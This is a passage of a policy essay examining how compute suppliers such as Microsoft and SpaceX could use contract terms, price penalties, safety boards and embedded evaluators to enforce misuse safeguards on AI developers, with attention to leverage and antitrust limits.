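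The sanction is more convincing. Microsoft told Reuters in May 2024 that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, so it would not depend on UAE courts. However, Microsoft would have to bring the case against a company it partly owns, and its president sits on that company's board. Microsoft also needs US export licences to send advanced chips to the UAE, so US officials can hold up the next shipment without proving a breach of the agreement.

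### The safety board that Microsoft reportedly bypassed

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, before any law required one. According to Microsoft (2023), the companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs a review before it is first released or used in another product. A compute provider that wanted to examine a developer's safeguards before launch could ask for a similar arrangement.

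This board's best-known failure was on the supplier's side. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. The magazine reported that in 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice.

OpenAI had little power to stop the test, because Microsoft had the model on its own servers and OpenAI could hardly punish the company that supplied its computing power. If a third party had run the key server described earlier, the model could not have started on Microsoft's machines until the board approved. A provider that requires tests before a developer releases a model should accept the same tests for its own products that use that model.

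### A panel to judge artificial general intelligence

For years, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI included a clause under which its rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The clause divided up commercial rights and had little to do with misuse, but it is a rare example of two companies trying to make contract terms depend on a model's abilities.

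*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows how the clause's wording changed. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as a system able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of danger, since a model that helps someone build a biological weapon might earn almost nothing. A misuse condition could have the same flaw if it counted blocked requests because they are easy to count.

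In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The panel had nothing to verify until OpenAI made one. A panel on misuse safeguards would need the power to start an inquiry itself or at the compute provider's request.

The October deal also allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met capability standards, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The companies did not publish the standards, which may have been meant to protect Microsoft's exclusive products. Still, the deal shows that a developer will accept a contractual limit on releasing weights. Microsoft in turn agreed to stay under a compute limit if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before AGI was declared. Although compute is easy to count, Microsoft would have been counting its own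 use.

Six months later, the two companies amended the deal again. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that its payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies, although the companies had said in February that it was unchanged. The panel apparently never ruled on anything. The April announcement doesn't mention the safety board or the standards for open-weight models, so it is unclear whether they remain in place.

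A compute provider and its customer can drop a safeguard from a private contract as soon as both find it inconvenient. The provider could make this harder by promising to publish any change to the safeguards, or by giving an outside auditor the right to object.

### Musk's right to "reclaim the compute"

In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk then wrote on X that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity". *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the press release did not include this condition and that it was unclear whether the contract did.

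SpaceX argued to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that it did not have to file the contracts. Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its own prospectus in October, but the list in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, includes no compute contract with SpaceX. Musk's public statement is therefore still the only evidence that the right exists.

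Even if the contract contains those words, they would make a poor safeguard. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what harms humanity, and calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Musk also runs a competing AI developer, now part of SpaceX. Anthropic can't tell from the phrase whether one user's attack on a hospital would count as harming humanity, or what it would have to do to keep access to the chips. Before agreeing to the lease, Musk spent time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they make Claude safe and was impressed, but a provider that depends on such conversations is still taking the developer's word.

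The companies' filings describe ordinary commercial exit terms. Under the terms SpaceX disclosed in May, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX*, a newsletter analysis of the filings by Cape Fear Advisors (2026), reports that by October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month once all the chips are running. Neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other.

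On those terms, SpaceX could not use the 90-day exit to take back any chips before about April 2027, even if Claude caused a disaster this month. The unpublished contracts probably allow a faster exit after a serious breach, as commercial contracts usually do, but outsiders can't tell which breaches would qualify.

From 2027 the 90-day exit could be more practical than the right Musk described, because SpaceX would not have to prove any harm. SpaceX could ask for an outside security test and give notice if Anthropic refused. So far, though, Musk has explained the exit in commercial terms. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him as saying SpaceX might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight". Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that when someone on X suggested in July that Musk could kill Anthropic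 by cutting off its compute, he promised not to sabotage the company.

In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya pointed out that SpaceX could give notice to end the contract during a shortage, then offer Anthropic a new one at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the termination clause works both ways, since SpaceX would earn less if compute became cheap (凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026)). A supplier that uses its bargaining power to raise the price has less left to demand safeguards.

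### Why a supplier might not enforce its terms

SpaceX earned about $5 billion, or 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, from a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Anthropic and Google together provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). Suspending Anthropic for 90 days would cost SpaceX about $9.3 billion, at $3.1 billion a month, unless it found another tenant. Microsoft has a similar problem with OpenAI, which committed in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Nvidia has the same kind of conflict of interest over diverted chips.

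Some compute suppliers own part of the AI companies they serve. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Rijo describes how Anthropic's suppliers lend it money and buy its shares. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. If a stricter misuse filter drove customers away, Anthropic could miss those targets and Google's stake could lose value.

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who violated its usage policy accounted for 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of about $33 billion. Many of these violations may have been far less serious than an attack on a hospital, but a developer that removed every violator would lose substantial revenue and need fewer chips.

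The same companies write precise conditions when money is at stake. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, accepts notes (a form of debt) in place of rent. Rijo reports that these notes carry 9% interest if Anthropic issues them in normal conditions and 13% if it does so during a "Breach Period". On $1 billion of notes, the difference is about $40 million a year.

A compute provider could copy this idea and raise its price by, say, 2% for as long as an agreed security test is overdue. Developers would find this threat far more believable than a threat to withdraw 50,000 chips, because carrying it out would earn the provider money. But a rich developer might treat the increase as a fee for skipping the test, so the price would have to keep rising.

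A developer can also switch providers. Anthropic has contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller suppliers, and its total commitments, including those unrelated to compute, are about $895 billion. The SpaceX agreements are worth at most 13% of that. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first, because Anthropic plans to replace expensive short-term compute with leased chips in dedicated facilities. As it does so, the cloud providers will lose leverage, and the companies that sell or lease the chips will matter more.

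OpenAI has gained similar freedom. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing in October 2025, and in April 2026 it let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google by then. Microsoft could have demanded much more in 2021, when it set up the joint safety board, than it can now.

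### Leverage during a shortage

A developer that is short of chips may not have time to change suppliers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth in early 2026 but instead grew at an annualized rate of 80-fold (Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026)). SpaceX could offer it more than 300 megawatts of capacity within the month. SpaceX was in a strong position to require an outside security test as part of the deal, but neither company has announced one.

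Anthropic still depends heavily on such suppliers. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, about half of its $9.9 billion in compute and infrastructure costs. Short-term compute made up a smaller share of its capacity, because it costs significantly more. Another $213.8 billion of its commitments either can be terminated or depend on conditions such as suppliers' financing. Nearly all of that spending falls after September 2027, and SpaceX can give notice months before then.

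A shortage also makes enforcement cheaper for the supplier. SpaceX told the SEC that it could "easily" redeploy Anthropic's capacity to other customers because compute was so scarce. It had a legal reason to say this, since a company must file contracts on which its business substantially depends, and easy redeployment suggests that it doesn't depend on this one. But if the claim is roughly true, the $9.3 billion loss in the earlier example would shrink to the cost of leaving the machines idle for a few weeks. In a glut, the supplier would struggle to find another customer for the capacity, and the customer could easily switch suppliers.

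The developer probably has more to lose. In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue:

$3.1 billion ÷ 0.58 ≈ $5.3 billion of revenue a month

This overstates the loss somewhat, because SpaceX's chips cost more than average and Anthropic could move its most profitable work to other clouds. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5.3 billion is an expected loss of $5.3 million, and Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a months-long audit at $1 million or more. A supplier should therefore be able to get a developer to accept an outside test, but it would have much more trouble making the developer withdraw a product that brings in billions.

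### Antitrust law and joint conditions

If one supplier demands tests and the others don't, a developer that dislikes tests can go to one of the others. The suppliers could prevent this by agreeing on common conditions, but US antitrust law makes that risky. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court confirmed that a company may generally announce its own terms and refuse to deal with anyone who rejects them, but competitors that agree to refuse a customer are in a weaker legal position.

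A good purpose does not necessarily protect companies that jointly refuse to sell to someone. In the 1930s, American dress designers jointly refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), holding that the boycott was not justified even if the copying was itself unlawful.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is even closer to the case of compute. A manufacturer of gas heaters complained that gas companies refused to supply gas for any heater without their trade association's seal of approval. The manufacturer alleged that the association's tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. If Google, Microsoft and SpaceX jointly refused chips to a developer that failed their safety test, the developer could make a very similar complaint,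 since all three also build AI models.

Courts have since become more tolerant of joint standards with a plausible public benefit. Suppliers could lower the risk by leaving the test to an independent body that publishes its criteria and applies them to everyone, including the suppliers' own models. Each supplier would then decide alone whether to require a pass. A law requiring the test would remove most of the problem, because the suppliers would no longer need to agree.

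### Evaluators inside the developer

Some US proposals from late 2026 would rely less on compute suppliers and more on outside evaluators working inside AI developers. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would place government evaluators in AI companies (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic seems willing to accept embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, but wants other measures to slow AI development to apply to the whole industry.

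An evaluator who works on site at the developer can learn things that a cloud provider cannot. If an engineer switches off the misuse filter for one important customer, the provider sees only that its chips are in use, while the evaluator can read the change log and ask the engineer why. A law could also place evaluators at a developer that owns its data centres and so has no outside cloud provider. But a US law may not bind a foreign developer, while a contract can, as Microsoft's contract with G42 does.

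Evaluators can grow too close to the people they watch. The US nuclear regulator keeps resident inspectors at operating power plants and rotates them partly to prevent this. A developer that picks and pays its own evaluator can also replace one who asks awkward questions. It can't replace a government evaluator this way, but it may fear that its secrets will reach intelligence agencies, or that officials will use a bad report to punish a company they dislike.

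An evaluator also needs a way to make the developer act on a finding, and the compute contract could supply one. The provider could require the developer to host an independent evaluator, who would tell the provider only whether the agreed safeguards were in place. This arrangement could start before Congress passes a law, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin.

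A large penalty would make the evaluator's job harder. If the developer could lose 50,000 chips over one bad report, its staff would be guarded with the evaluator, and the evaluator might hesitate to report a filter that had been off for an hour. The evaluator could report the same fault much more easily if the penalty were a 2% price increase until the developer fixed the filter.
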